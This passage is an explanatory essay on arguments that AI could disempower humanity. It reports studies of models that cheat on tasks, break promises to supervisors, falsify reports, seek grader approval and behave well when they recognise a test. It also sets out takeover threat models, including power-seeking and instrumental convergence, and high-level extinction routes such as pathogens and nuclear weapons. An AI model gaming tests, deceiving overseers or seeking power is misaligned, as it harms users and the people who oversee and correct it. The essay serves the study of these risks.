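Premise 2 doesn't have to depend on these comparisons. Grace and Young also describe an argument about "competent non-aligned agents". In this argument, people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, but will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare. Because developers will build or select the systems to be highly competent, the systems will gain the power to achieve their goals. The conclusion is that AI will control most of the future and steer it against human interests.

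The first step is easy to believe because a system that can do a whole job unsupervised is worth a great deal to a company and could be worth even more to an army. The case for the second step rests partly on probability. Suppose twenty organisations can each build a system powerful enough to displace humans, and each has a 95% chance of giving it harmless goals. If those chances are independent, the probability that all twenty succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36%. That leaves about a 64% chance that at least one of them builds a dangerous system, even though every developer is quite careful.

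The same numbers make the last step harder to defend. People could use the nineteen harmless systems to detect and oppose a single dangerous one, which would prevail only if it were well ahead of the others or if attack were much easier than defence. But the systems' chances of being dangerous are probably not independent, because developers who share training methods will tend to succeed or fail together. The worst case is therefore a flaw that nearly all the systems share and that nobody finds until they are powerful.

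A further objection is that this argument seems to apply to corporations too. They have their own goals, are more competent than any individual, and don't always act in the public interest, but people don't usually regard them as an existential risk. The difference may be that corporations consist of people, who can leave, leak documents, disobey orders or go to prison. A corporation staffed entirely by AI would not have that safeguard.

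### Why power serves almost any goal

Many AI researchers think all these arguments wrongly assume that machines will want to rule. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, has said that AI will not have self-preservation instincts or destructive emotions unless people build them in. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks people who fear a robot takeover are projecting an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

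Russell, who quotes both, answers that nobody has to build these things in. Suppose a machine's only objective is to compute as many digits of pi as it can. It has no feelings about death, but it will compute no more digits if people switch it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computers would produce more digits, so it also has a reason to acquire computers and electricity, and to stop people from taking them back. A machine built to make paper clips would have the same reasons. Very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful, including gaining power. This pattern is usually called *instrumental convergence*.

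The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell replies that it might understand this and carry on anyway, because its objective does not include avoiding those problems. He relies on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Russell says that making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it refuse to visit addresses divisible by 17.

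Power would therefore be useful to the pi machine, but whether a real system would try to get it also depends on the system's goal and its chance of success. The goal has to be one that more power would serve. Pi has endless digits, so more power would always help the pi machine compute more of them, but a system asked to translate a letter by noon gains nothing from power it would get after noon. The system must also expect to succeed, because a failed attempt would probably get it shut down. Russell says people can no more switch off a superintelligent machine than beat the Go-playing program AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. But Go gives both players the same kind of moves, whereas people start out in control of the machine's electricity supply.

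Other motives may also keep an AI from seeking power. More money and influence would help most people get what they want, yet most people don't try to take over the world. This is partly because they would fail, but also because many of them care about others or would hate being in charge. Training might give AI systems a similar mixture of motives, or it might produce something closer to the pi machine.

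LeCun's objection fails as a general reassurance, because a system could seek power without emotions. But this reply to him works best for goals that are large and long-lasting, and Ngo's claim about agency is that AI will have such goals. Instrumental convergence explains what would follow if that claim were true, but it gives no reason to believe the claim.

### Capability in 2026

The evidence for Ngo's claim about intelligence is much stronger now than when he made it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with an internal version of Claude, the company's AI model. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof takes up about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check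 every step. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof as correct.

Alpöge started from the work of Sergei Stepanov, who proved an analogous result in an easier setting in 1969. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge found a chain of transformations to replace it. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, and Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and reports that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medalist, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

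A machine has therefore surpassed the best humans in one of the most demanding kinds of reasoning. But a human guided the approach, and a program can check each step of a proof, so an AI can easily discard its mistakes. Most contests for power lack such a check. Nobody can verify a plan for winning over a parliament that way, and a failed attempt would alert the other side. The proof also gave Claude no power over anyone. It is strong evidence that AI can surpass people at intellectual work, but much weaker evidence that AI will surpass them at the tasks by which humans keep control.

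### What AI systems aim at

Evidence about goals is harder to get, because a system may do what its developers want without sharing their goals. Companies train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

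Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and that users prefer single ones. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often each used double quotation marks:

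*gap = rate when the grader wants double and users want single − rate when the grader wants single and users want double*

The gap would be 1 for a model that always obeyed the grader, −1 for one that always obeyed users, and 0 for one that ignored both. The grader and users have to conflict in this design because, if the documents had described only the grader's taste, a helpful model might have guessed that users shared it.

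The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They also tested other aspects of coding style, and set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and an imaginary European law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users, leadership and the law against each other without the grader, so the models had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

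In another test, which involved honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. When Højmark and colleagues had taught a late version that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, it broke the promise 87% of the time. When they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants finished tasks, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A similar difference appeared in a test that tempted the models to falsify reports.

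This is good evidence for part of Ngo's claim about misalignment. OpenAI did not intend to build a model whose honesty depended on what it believed about its grader, and the tendency grew during training. But the evidence comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. The results also don't show how the models would have behaved after safety training.

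In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published test results showing how often AI agents running on models already on the market cheat, by exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports the cheating rates over 25 scenarios as 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

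This wide spread counts against the view that misalignment simply comes with intelligence. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available, and they are near the honest end. Developers' choices evidently make a large difference. But the argument about many developers depends on the worst systems, not the average. Even a low rate can matter, because agents have chances to cheat many times a day, according to Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026). At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with a hundred such chances a day would cheat at least once on most days.

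Some models may also be behaving well because they recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which a model infers that it is being tested and picks the answer it predicts the testers want. Low cheating rates could therefore understate how often models cheat outside tests. Catalogues of bad behaviour have the opposite bias. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both deception and going beyond what the agent was supposed to do, but a list of incidents doesn't show how rare they are. Anthropic gives a similar warning about failure rates from its own searches, which deliberately look for interesting failures. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. That finding is harder to discount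 because the institute was measuring what models can do, not looking for cheating.

None of this is evidence that AI systems seek power. A model that cheats on a programming task takes a shortcut to a goal that ends with the task. Gray Swan's cheating rates and the experiments on o3 don't measure whether a model would take lasting control over people if it could. A model that acts to get its grader's approval is fairly easy to govern, as long as people control the grader and can see what the model is doing.

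Whether a model that seeks approval would also seek power depends on why it wants approval. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. The second kind would have the long-term goals that Ngo describes, and no reason to keep pleasing its graders once they could no longer affect it. The method can't distinguish the two kinds, because both do what they believe the grader rewards. So agency, the claim Ngo was least confident about in 2020, still has the least direct evidence.

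There is no direct test of control either, since no AI system has yet seriously tried to take it from humanity. The animal comparison and the reasoning about power make it plausible that a much more capable system with conflicting goals would win. That is enough to support premise 2, which says that AI *may* end human dominance, but not enough for a confident estimate of how likely that is. Even a sound argument that AI would gain vast power would need a further step to show that humans would lose theirs, as Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*.

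## Three kinds of power humans could lose

That further step is harder than it looks because "power" has more than one meaning. A company that invents a better battery can gain power without reducing anyone else's, whereas a general who seizes a country takes power from everyone else there. Bales, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will gain a great deal of power and asks what humans would then lose. He describes three possible losses, which can happen separately. Which of them happen matters for premise 3, because a world in which people can't feed themselves is very different from one in which they live well but have no say in the future.

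### Power over people and power to do things

One person has *power over* another to the extent that they can get the other to do things they would not otherwise do. A person has *power to* do things to the extent that they can carry out a wide range of actions. A hermit who owns a fertile valley has plenty of power to do things but no power over anybody, while a prison guard has a lot of power over the prisoners but perhaps little power to change anything else.

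Being under someone's power is not always a loss. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players consent, and the coach uses the power to improve their skills and careers, so it would be odd to say the coach disempowers them. If the coach made injured players compete by threatening to ruin them, the power would be illegitimate and the players would suffer *domination*. Bales doesn't settle what makes power illegitimate, but one likely factor is whether its holder could use it against people's interests or without regard for them.

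On a well-known view in political philosophy, it is enough that the holder *could* use the power this way. Bales thinks very capable AI systems in charge of armies and economies would plausibly have such power over humans, even if they never used it. He therefore focuses mostly on the harder question of whether they would use it.

*Incapacitation* is losing the ability to build a flourishing life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and finding something worth doing. If automated companies bought so much farmland and water that most people could no longer afford to eat, those people would be incapacitated even if no machine gave them orders.

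Researchers who study today's chatbots use "disempowerment" in a narrower sense. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) applies the term when a conversation with an AI assistant distorts a user's picture of reality, or leads the user to judgments and actions that are not authentically their own. For example, someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest might be pressured, without realizing it, into ranking economic needs above the environment. A loss of skill alone doesn't count. Incapacitation concerns what people are able to do, so one bad conversation would not amount to it, but a widespread loss of the skills people need to run their lives might.

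*Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. Bales applies the term strictly to the species as a whole. Humanity keeps its influence whether people decide things by democratic consultation or a single dictator decides them on a whim, because in both cases a human plays the central role. Humanity would therefore not be disenfranchised if one person ruled the world with obedient AI systems, though billions of people would suffer domination.

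Humans could also lose influence without AI gaining it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. They observe that influence over things is not enough to get people what they want, since a farmer who can't cook will go hungry even after a great harvest. In their account, control always depends on who has it and at what level. For example, a government might have lost control of its tax software and still control how much tax people pay. AI could take control away from people simply by disrupting the systems they rely on to achieve their goals, without any machine being in charge.

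None of the three losses is quite the same as losing dominance, meaning the ability to prevail. A builder who takes the ground under an ant hill prevails over the ants without getting them to do anything. AI could likewise prevail over people by taking what people need, without having power over them in Bales's sense. Disenfranchisement is closest to what premise 3 is about, because it is the loss of the ability to steer.

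### Why AI's gain need not be humans' loss

A simple argument for expecting human disempowerment is that whenever one party gains power, another loses it, so humans will probably lose power if AI systems gain it. Bales shows that this argument uses "power" in two senses.

Power over others always has a loser, but power to do things need not. If a researcher finds a cure for cancer and grows rich, both the researcher and the patients can do more than before. AI systems would have reason to seek this second kind of power. The pi machine, for instance, would need computers and electricity but would have no use for authority over people as such. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow, because the premise about losers is true of power over others, while the premise about what AI will gain is true of power to do things.

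Humans might still lose out, because an increase in one party's power can incidentally reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) demonstrates this on a small scale, in simulated worlds where an AI assistant helps one user while a bystander is present. When the assistant could intervene directly and tried to infer the user's goal, the bystander lost power in 96% of the worlds. When it tried to maximise the user's power to affect the world, the bystander lost power in 27%. More capable assistants did not always do more damage. These worlds are far too simple for estimating how often this would happen in real life, but the results show that how often helping one person disempowers another can depend heavily on what the assistant is trying to achieve.

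Bales offers two ways to repair the argument. One is to show that AI would seek power over humans as a means to its other goals. The other is to show that AI would leave humans with less power by the way it gains or uses its own power to do things.

### If AI needs people, or has something to fear from them

An AI system might seek power over people because their labour could help it achieve its goals, or because people who were free to act might switch it off or build a rival. Bales assumes that the system's goals include no respect for human flourishing, so it would be taking control for its own ends. On one view, this would be domination, because power over people is domination unless its holder uses it in order to benefit them. On a more lenient view, power over people isn't domination if they in fact benefit from it, so an AI that simply paid people well to work for it would not be dominating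 them.

Domination also wouldn't have to cause the other two losses. A rich AI system could hire people and let them live comfortably. It could protect itself by restricting their access to a few dangerous technologies, much as governments do now.

The argument for worse outcomes depends on what Bales calls broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales. His example is a system for trading stocks. If its goal is only to advise on one trade within the next minute, it has little reason to care who runs civilisation. But if its goal is to make as much money as possible, at any time and by any means, it might try to get as much work out of people as it can and treat even slight interference as a threat. It would also have a reason to use all of civilisation's resources for that goal. Only a broad goal like this makes large-scale incapacitation and disenfranchisement likely. Many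 systems with modest goals might together have a similar effect, but Bales leaves that possibility aside as too complicated to assess in the same paper.

The argument also works only within a middle range of capability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. AI systems below it are too weak to overpower humans. Systems above it can do every job better than people and have nothing to fear from them, so they have no reason to control them. On the threat from people, a comment in *But why would the AI kill us?* estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to cut the chance of serious trouble from humanity to below one in a billion.

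If AI improves gradually, it should pass through the middle range, where it could overpower humanity but would still need people, unless any system able to overpower humanity could already do without it. The range plausibly exists, because abilities don't all have to improve together. A system could be superb at strategy and hacking and still need people to repair its power stations, which is roughly the dependence that Richards and colleagues describe. This phase may be temporary. Bales suggests that a system might disempower people for a while and then leave them alone once it no longer needed or feared them.

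Finally, force has to benefit an AI more than trade. Like a country fighting a rival, an AI could lose more than it gained from a conflict, especially if people had other AI systems on their side. It might do better by buying human labour. But trade can also be a source of power. Critics have accused both the World Bank and China's Belt and Road Initiative of using economic ties to control weaker countries.

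Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, attacks the idea that trade would protect humans. His essay, MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It considers the economic law of comparative advantage, which people often cite to show that a weaker party always has something to sell. Take two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

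| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. Yet if Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries save time. Yudkowsky accepts this arithmetic, but points out that it assumes both countries continue to exist. It compares only trading with not trading, and omits the option of taking Sylvania's land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work was not always worth the price of their hay.

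Yudkowsky is right that comparative advantage can't rule out conquest. But Bales's case for trade rests mainly on what an AI would lose by fighting, and Yudkowsky has in mind superintelligent systems that would lose almost nothing by fighting humans. Those systems are above the Goldilocks zone. Within the zone, humans are by definition still useful or dangerous, so an AI would have the most to gain from a deal there. Bales says the balance of abilities in the zone might favour trade, though he adds that force is sometimes the most effective way to get useful labour. If the balance does favour trade, the argument from labour and fear is weak at exactly the levels of capability where it applies.

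### If AI only needs resources

The other repaired argument applies even if AI is indifferent to people. Systems that seek power to do things will seek money, land, energy and factories. They might create some of these, for instance by inventing a way to mine ores that were previously out of reach, but they might also take them from people or use up a limited supply. If the systems took nearly everything, people could no longer feed themselves or build a decent society, and would be both incapacitated and disenfranchised. Bales quotes Yudkowsky's extreme version from 2008: "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else."

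An AI that neither needs nor fears humans can still drain their rivers, so this danger, unlike the danger from labour and fear, can keep growing however capable AI becomes. It again depends on broadly scoped goals, because a system with modest goals will take few resources. But Bales allows that enough modest systems outside human control might together strip the world of resources.

Such systems would have to give up very little to leave people enough sunlight, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. MIRI's essay calculates that for an AI collecting all of that light, sparing the Earth's share would be like Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of a $170 billion fortune. But Yudkowsky notes that Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who could use it. An AI would likewise have no reason to spare even this small share unless it had at least some interest in doing so.

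Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepts that point but is more hopeful that AI systems would have an interest in keeping humans alive. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses about an 85% chance that systems which had seized power would have at least a small motive to do so. They might care slightly about people, or other powerful beings might reward them for it. Keeping people alive would probably delay the systems' industrial expansion by less than a month. Allowing for other ways people could die, including in the takeover itself, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25%, and expects about half of all people to die.

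These are guesses, and Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, thinks people would fight back, and expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. But on Greenblatt's figures, three in four takeovers would leave survivors, who would have no power. An AI with only a small motive to keep them alive might not give them much of a life either. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might boil the oceans and keep humans in a shelter.

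### A flourishing Earth in a galaxy run by AI

Bales also describes a much gentler outcome, in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing civilisation there, while AI systems take over the rest of the Milky Way and build a galaxy-wide civilisation. This might happen because the systems have a minimal concern for human flourishing and autonomy, or because humans have weapons so destructive, and so well protected against a first strike, that taking the Earth is not worth the risk.

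People on this Earth have largely been disenfranchised, because almost everything civilisation does from then on happens elsewhere and they have no say in it. They have not been incapacitated, since they can build good lives. Nobody is actively dominating them either, since no machine tells them what to do.

Whether humans are dominated in the weaker sense, of being subject to a power that others could use, depends on why the machines leave them alone. If the machines are just being considerate, humans are in the position of gorillas in a reserve. If human weapons keep the machines away, humans can still get their way at home on what matters most to them. They would then have kept a good part of the dominance they lost in the first case, even if the two Earths looked identical for a thousand years.

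Humans have never run any of the galaxy, so it is not obvious that being shut out of it is a loss. Bales defines disenfranchisement by the influence humanity would otherwise have had. By that definition, the loss is great if people would have settled thousands of planets without AI, but very small if they would never have left the solar system. He also accepts that some people would not call this outcome disempowerment. He thinks the word fits better the worse the outcome is. How bad it is depends partly on whether the machines build something morally good out there, and partly on whether morality is insatiable, meaning that as many resources as possible should be used for good ends.

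He adds that it matters when the judgment is made, and gives the example of a society of humans and AI in which AI has most of the influence. If the AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, it might be just for them to have the larger say. But people deciding today whether to build such systems could still reasonably prefer not to, and it may be wrong to create such a society even if it would be fair to everyone living in it.

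### How much the arguments assume

Bales ends with ten claims that bear on how badly AI would disempower humans. Four are about goals: some AI systems will be goal-driven, some of their goals will be broadly scoped, humans will fail to make those goals compatible with human flourishing, and seeking power will help achieve them. Three are about the systems' position: they will be more capable than humans at many relevant tasks, they will be more numerous, and people will hand them a lot of power. The other three are that the Goldilocks zone exists, that force works better than cooperation, and that AI, in seeking the power to do things, will deprive others of that power.

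Radical disempowerment isn't guaranteed even with all ten, and it doesn't require them all. The argument from resources, for example, doesn't need the Goldilocks zone. Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if AI turns out as Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine it, far more capable than humans and with unlimited ambitions. But he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

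The claim about capability has become much easier to believe since Bales wrote this in 2024. The claim about broadly scoped goals has gained much less support, for the same reasons that agency is the weakest part of Ngo's argument. This gap is serious because both repaired arguments need such goals to get from some loss of power to a loss big enough for premise 3. Milder losses don't require broadly scoped goals, since an AI system with a modest goal and a strong bargaining position could still pressure people into doing what it wants.

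### Whether people could get their power back

Even total disempowerment would not be an existential catastrophe if people could reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October, build this condition into their definitions. They distinguish three outcomes, which may overlap:

- *Human extinction*: no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain.
- *Irreversible civilisational collapse*: people may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation.
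- *Permanent human disempowerment*: humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and has no realistic way to restore it, even if people are alive and prosperous.

Under the last definition, humans don't lose power just by handing decisions to machines. To keep it, they need to be able to challenge decisions, change the goals that systems work towards and replace systems that behave badly, but they don't need to supervise every action or understand every part of a power grid. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that formal authority could outlast this ability. A parliament might keep its legal right to switch off the AI that runs the grid, but it could not realistically use that right if nobody remembered how to run the grid without the AI and the population would starve while people learned.

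Permanence is hard to establish. If people have not recovered by a certain date, that doesn't prove they never will, so Sienicki and Sienicki require an explanation of why every realistic route back is closed. This is difficult to explain for a human tyranny, because tyrants die, their heirs quarrel and their soldiers change sides. AI systems don't age, and they could replace the soldiers. But they might break down or come into conflict with each other, and either could give people a chance to recover. A defender of premise 3 has to argue that neither would happen, or that people could not take advantage of it.

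The same paper explains why disempowerment is easy to leave out of an estimate of risk. Let *C* be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation in which AI plays a part, and let *E* be any of the three permanent outcomes. Then:

*P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C)*

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, and the chance that it leads to a permanent outcome is also 10%. The chance of a permanent outcome through catastrophe is then 1%. Suppose also that there is a 3% chance that people lose their influence for good without a catastrophe, perhaps through a series of small, sensible-looking decisions. The total is 4%, and someone who studied only disasters would miss three-quarters of it. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimates of their own.

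### Surviving without power

A study of extinction by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, shows how much an assessment of AI's threat depends on which outcome is considered. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led the study, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American in May 2025. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They looked at three methods an AI might use to kill everyone, and asked only whether it could succeed, not whether it would try.

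Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would most likely survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. Disease is a more plausible way to cause extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought a combination of designed pathogens could come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Speeding up ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could, if an AI managed to have them made in secret.

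Vermeer's team concludes that human extinction would be very hard, though not impossible, for AI to cause. They thought an AI would fail unless it aimed for extinction, controlled the key physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept operating after society had collapsed.

This is reassuring about extinction, at least by the methods the team examined, but it does not settle whether humans would keep their power. The team deliberately counted only complete extinction, so a world in which eight billion people lived under permanent AI rule would have counted as a failure for the AI. Two of the four requirements also no longer apply if the AI aims to rule people rather than kill them. It would not need to want extinction or to manage without humans, since they would still be there to maintain its machines. Humans are hard to exterminate because they are numerous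 and spread out, but living somewhere remote would not give survivors more influence over civilisation.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of such dangers, similarly objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that those who seize power rarely kill everyone they want to rule. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one death for every 8,000 people in the country. The group adds that an AI in control could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed.

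The example supports the claim that conquest takes far fewer deaths than extinction. It is less useful for understanding how an AI would take control, because the Germans already had an army in the country. The Dutch also escaped domination after five years, when other countries' armies drove the Germans out. If AI systems ruled the whole world, no outside army could intervene, so people could regain control only through their own efforts or because of divisions among the AI systems.

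### Four scenarios compared

The table below shows how the losses combine in different futures. Under a human dictator, one person uses obedient AI to rule the world. Under benevolent guardians, machines that nobody can overrule look after people well. In prosperous dependence, people are rich but rely on AI systems they can no longer direct or replace. Their comfort might not last, since *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how citizens of a highly capable AI-run state could struggle to keep their basic autonomy and dignity.

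| Scenario | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement | Permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dictator using AI | Yes, by a human | Depends on how the dictator rules | No, because a human still decides | Perhaps, if AI replaces everyone who could rebel and the regime survives each succession |
| Benevolent machine guardians | Disputed: they rule for people's benefit, but could stop doing so | No | Yes | Yes, if people can never dismiss them |
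| Prosperous dependence | Not necessarily, as there may be no ruler | Not while prosperity lasts | Yes, to the extent that people can't change course | Only if people can't regain the skills and institutions to manage without AI |
| Extinction | Perhaps beforehand, but not afterwards | Yes, totally | Yes, unless machines carry out a plan that humans left behind | Yes |

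## Losing influence gradually, without a takeover

The arguments for a takeover depend on AI systems having large, long-term goals, and there is still little evidence of such goals. Bales left aside the possibility that many systems with modest goals might together disempower people. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, explores a similar possibility. In its scenario, no machine tries to seize power and each system may do more or less what its owner asks, but people still end up unable to command resources or influence events. If the paper is right, premise 2 can be true even if Ngo's claim about agency is false.

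### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, cultures and governments, for all their injustices, give people much of what they want. This is partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But these institutions also depend on human work and thought. A mine owner who cares nothing for the miners must still pay them enough to turn up, and a dictator must keep the soldiers loyal. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate control, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

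In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at about 60% of GDP, the value of everything the country produces, for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. So people do most of the producing and most of the buying. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to more complicated jobs. AI may compete with workers at almost all mental work, including the jobs they would have moved to. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would be slower than its rivals and might go out of business. Workers would also have less reason to spend years learning a skill that a machine may soon have, which would give firms even more reason to buy the machine.

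Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe result. In the milder one, people may be richer than today, thanks to shares or a basic income, but they control a shrinking part of a growing economy. Most of that economy is devoted to building and running computers for purposes unrelated to people. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities, though entertainment might be very cheap. Wages may not fall early enough to warn people of either result. In a simplified model in the paper, they rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

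Culture has had a similar safeguard. Harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so a belief that ruined every community that held it tended to die out. If AI systems write, recommend and pass on most of what people read and watch, an idea could thrive while its human followers suffered. The paper's real example is mild. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Companies trained later models on text that included news stories about Sydney, and unrelated models could slip into the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The behaviour had spread from machine to machine, but AI companies disliked it and were still able to suppress it, and they now usually train their products to avoid it.

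Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good, so governments, for instance, can't be counted on to protect workers from companies. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape laws and attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people would have a similar motive, and more money as they replaced more people. Stopping the process would also require countries to cooperate, because one that gave up the economic benefits of AI to keep its people in charge could end up weaker than one that didn't.

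### A state that no longer taxes wages

Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $75 billion from taxes on what workers earn and spend and $25 billion from taxes on company profits. If a quarter of the workers strike for a month over a new law, the government loses about $1.6 billion in taxes from workers, and more as idle factories stop making profits. That gives it good reason to negotiate. It also has good reason to fund schools and hospitals, because educated, healthy workers earn more and pay more tax.

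Now suppose AI does most of the work and the government's income has doubled. Taxes on profits bring in $190 billion, and workers contribute only $10 billion. The same strike costs about $0.2 billion, and the factories keep running. The government can easily afford a basic income for everyone, and may well pay one. But citizens now depend on the government for money, and it gets little of its revenue from them. Spending on schools brings the treasury almost no return. Ministers worry more about a large AI company moving abroad than about strikers.

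The figures are invented, but Kulveit and colleagues describe the same reversal. Redistribution makes up for people's lost wages, but it gives the state economic power over the people it supports. They compare such a state to rentier states, countries funded by oil revenue, whose governments can be less responsive to citizens because they don't need to tax them.

The comparison has exceptions. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is a healthy democracy, though it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes its people. Pensioners are another difficulty for the theory. Most don't work, and many live on state support, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. A defender of the theory could reply that pensioners have working children and that workers expect to become pensioners. Nobody knows whether votes would still influence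 politicians in a country where almost nobody worked.

The argument therefore also has to explain how elections would stop mattering. Kulveit and colleagues base much of their explanation on the police and the army. Rulers have always had to consider that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could do the soldiers' work, and could predict protests and break them up before they grew. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws too complicated for anyone to follow. This step is the most speculative, but the rest of the argument depends on it, because a country could lose most of its wage taxes and remain a democracy if it kept human soldiers and judges.

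Military competition makes it harder to keep humans in control, because a military that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. The United States benefited from human control on the Soviet side in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles and the officer on duty correctly judged it a false alarm.

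### Losing the ability to decide

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, assumes instead that AI acts in people's best interests and makes better decisions than they do about work, money and even whom to date. Because deciding alone would lead to worse results, people would consult the AI more and more, lose the skill of deciding through lack of practice, and so have still more reason to consult it. Scientific American's 2023 essay *AI Is an Existential Threat* made a similar point about judgment. Humanity would survive losing such skills, but its way of life would be poorer.

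Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court takes away a person's right to run their own life and appoints a guardian. The singer Britney Spears spent thirteen years in one while performing around the world. The comparison conveys how it might feel to have a competent guardian. But Spears could ask a judge to end the conservatorship, and eventually a judge did. Humanity under an AI guardian would be much worse off than Spears unless it also had a court to apply to, in which case it would be about as well off.

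Driving is a good case for giving up control. Krook cites a study in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than human drivers. Krook worries that such a car might refuse to take its owner to a friend's birthday party on a rainy night. That would be annoying, but a regulator could order the manufacturer to change the rule.

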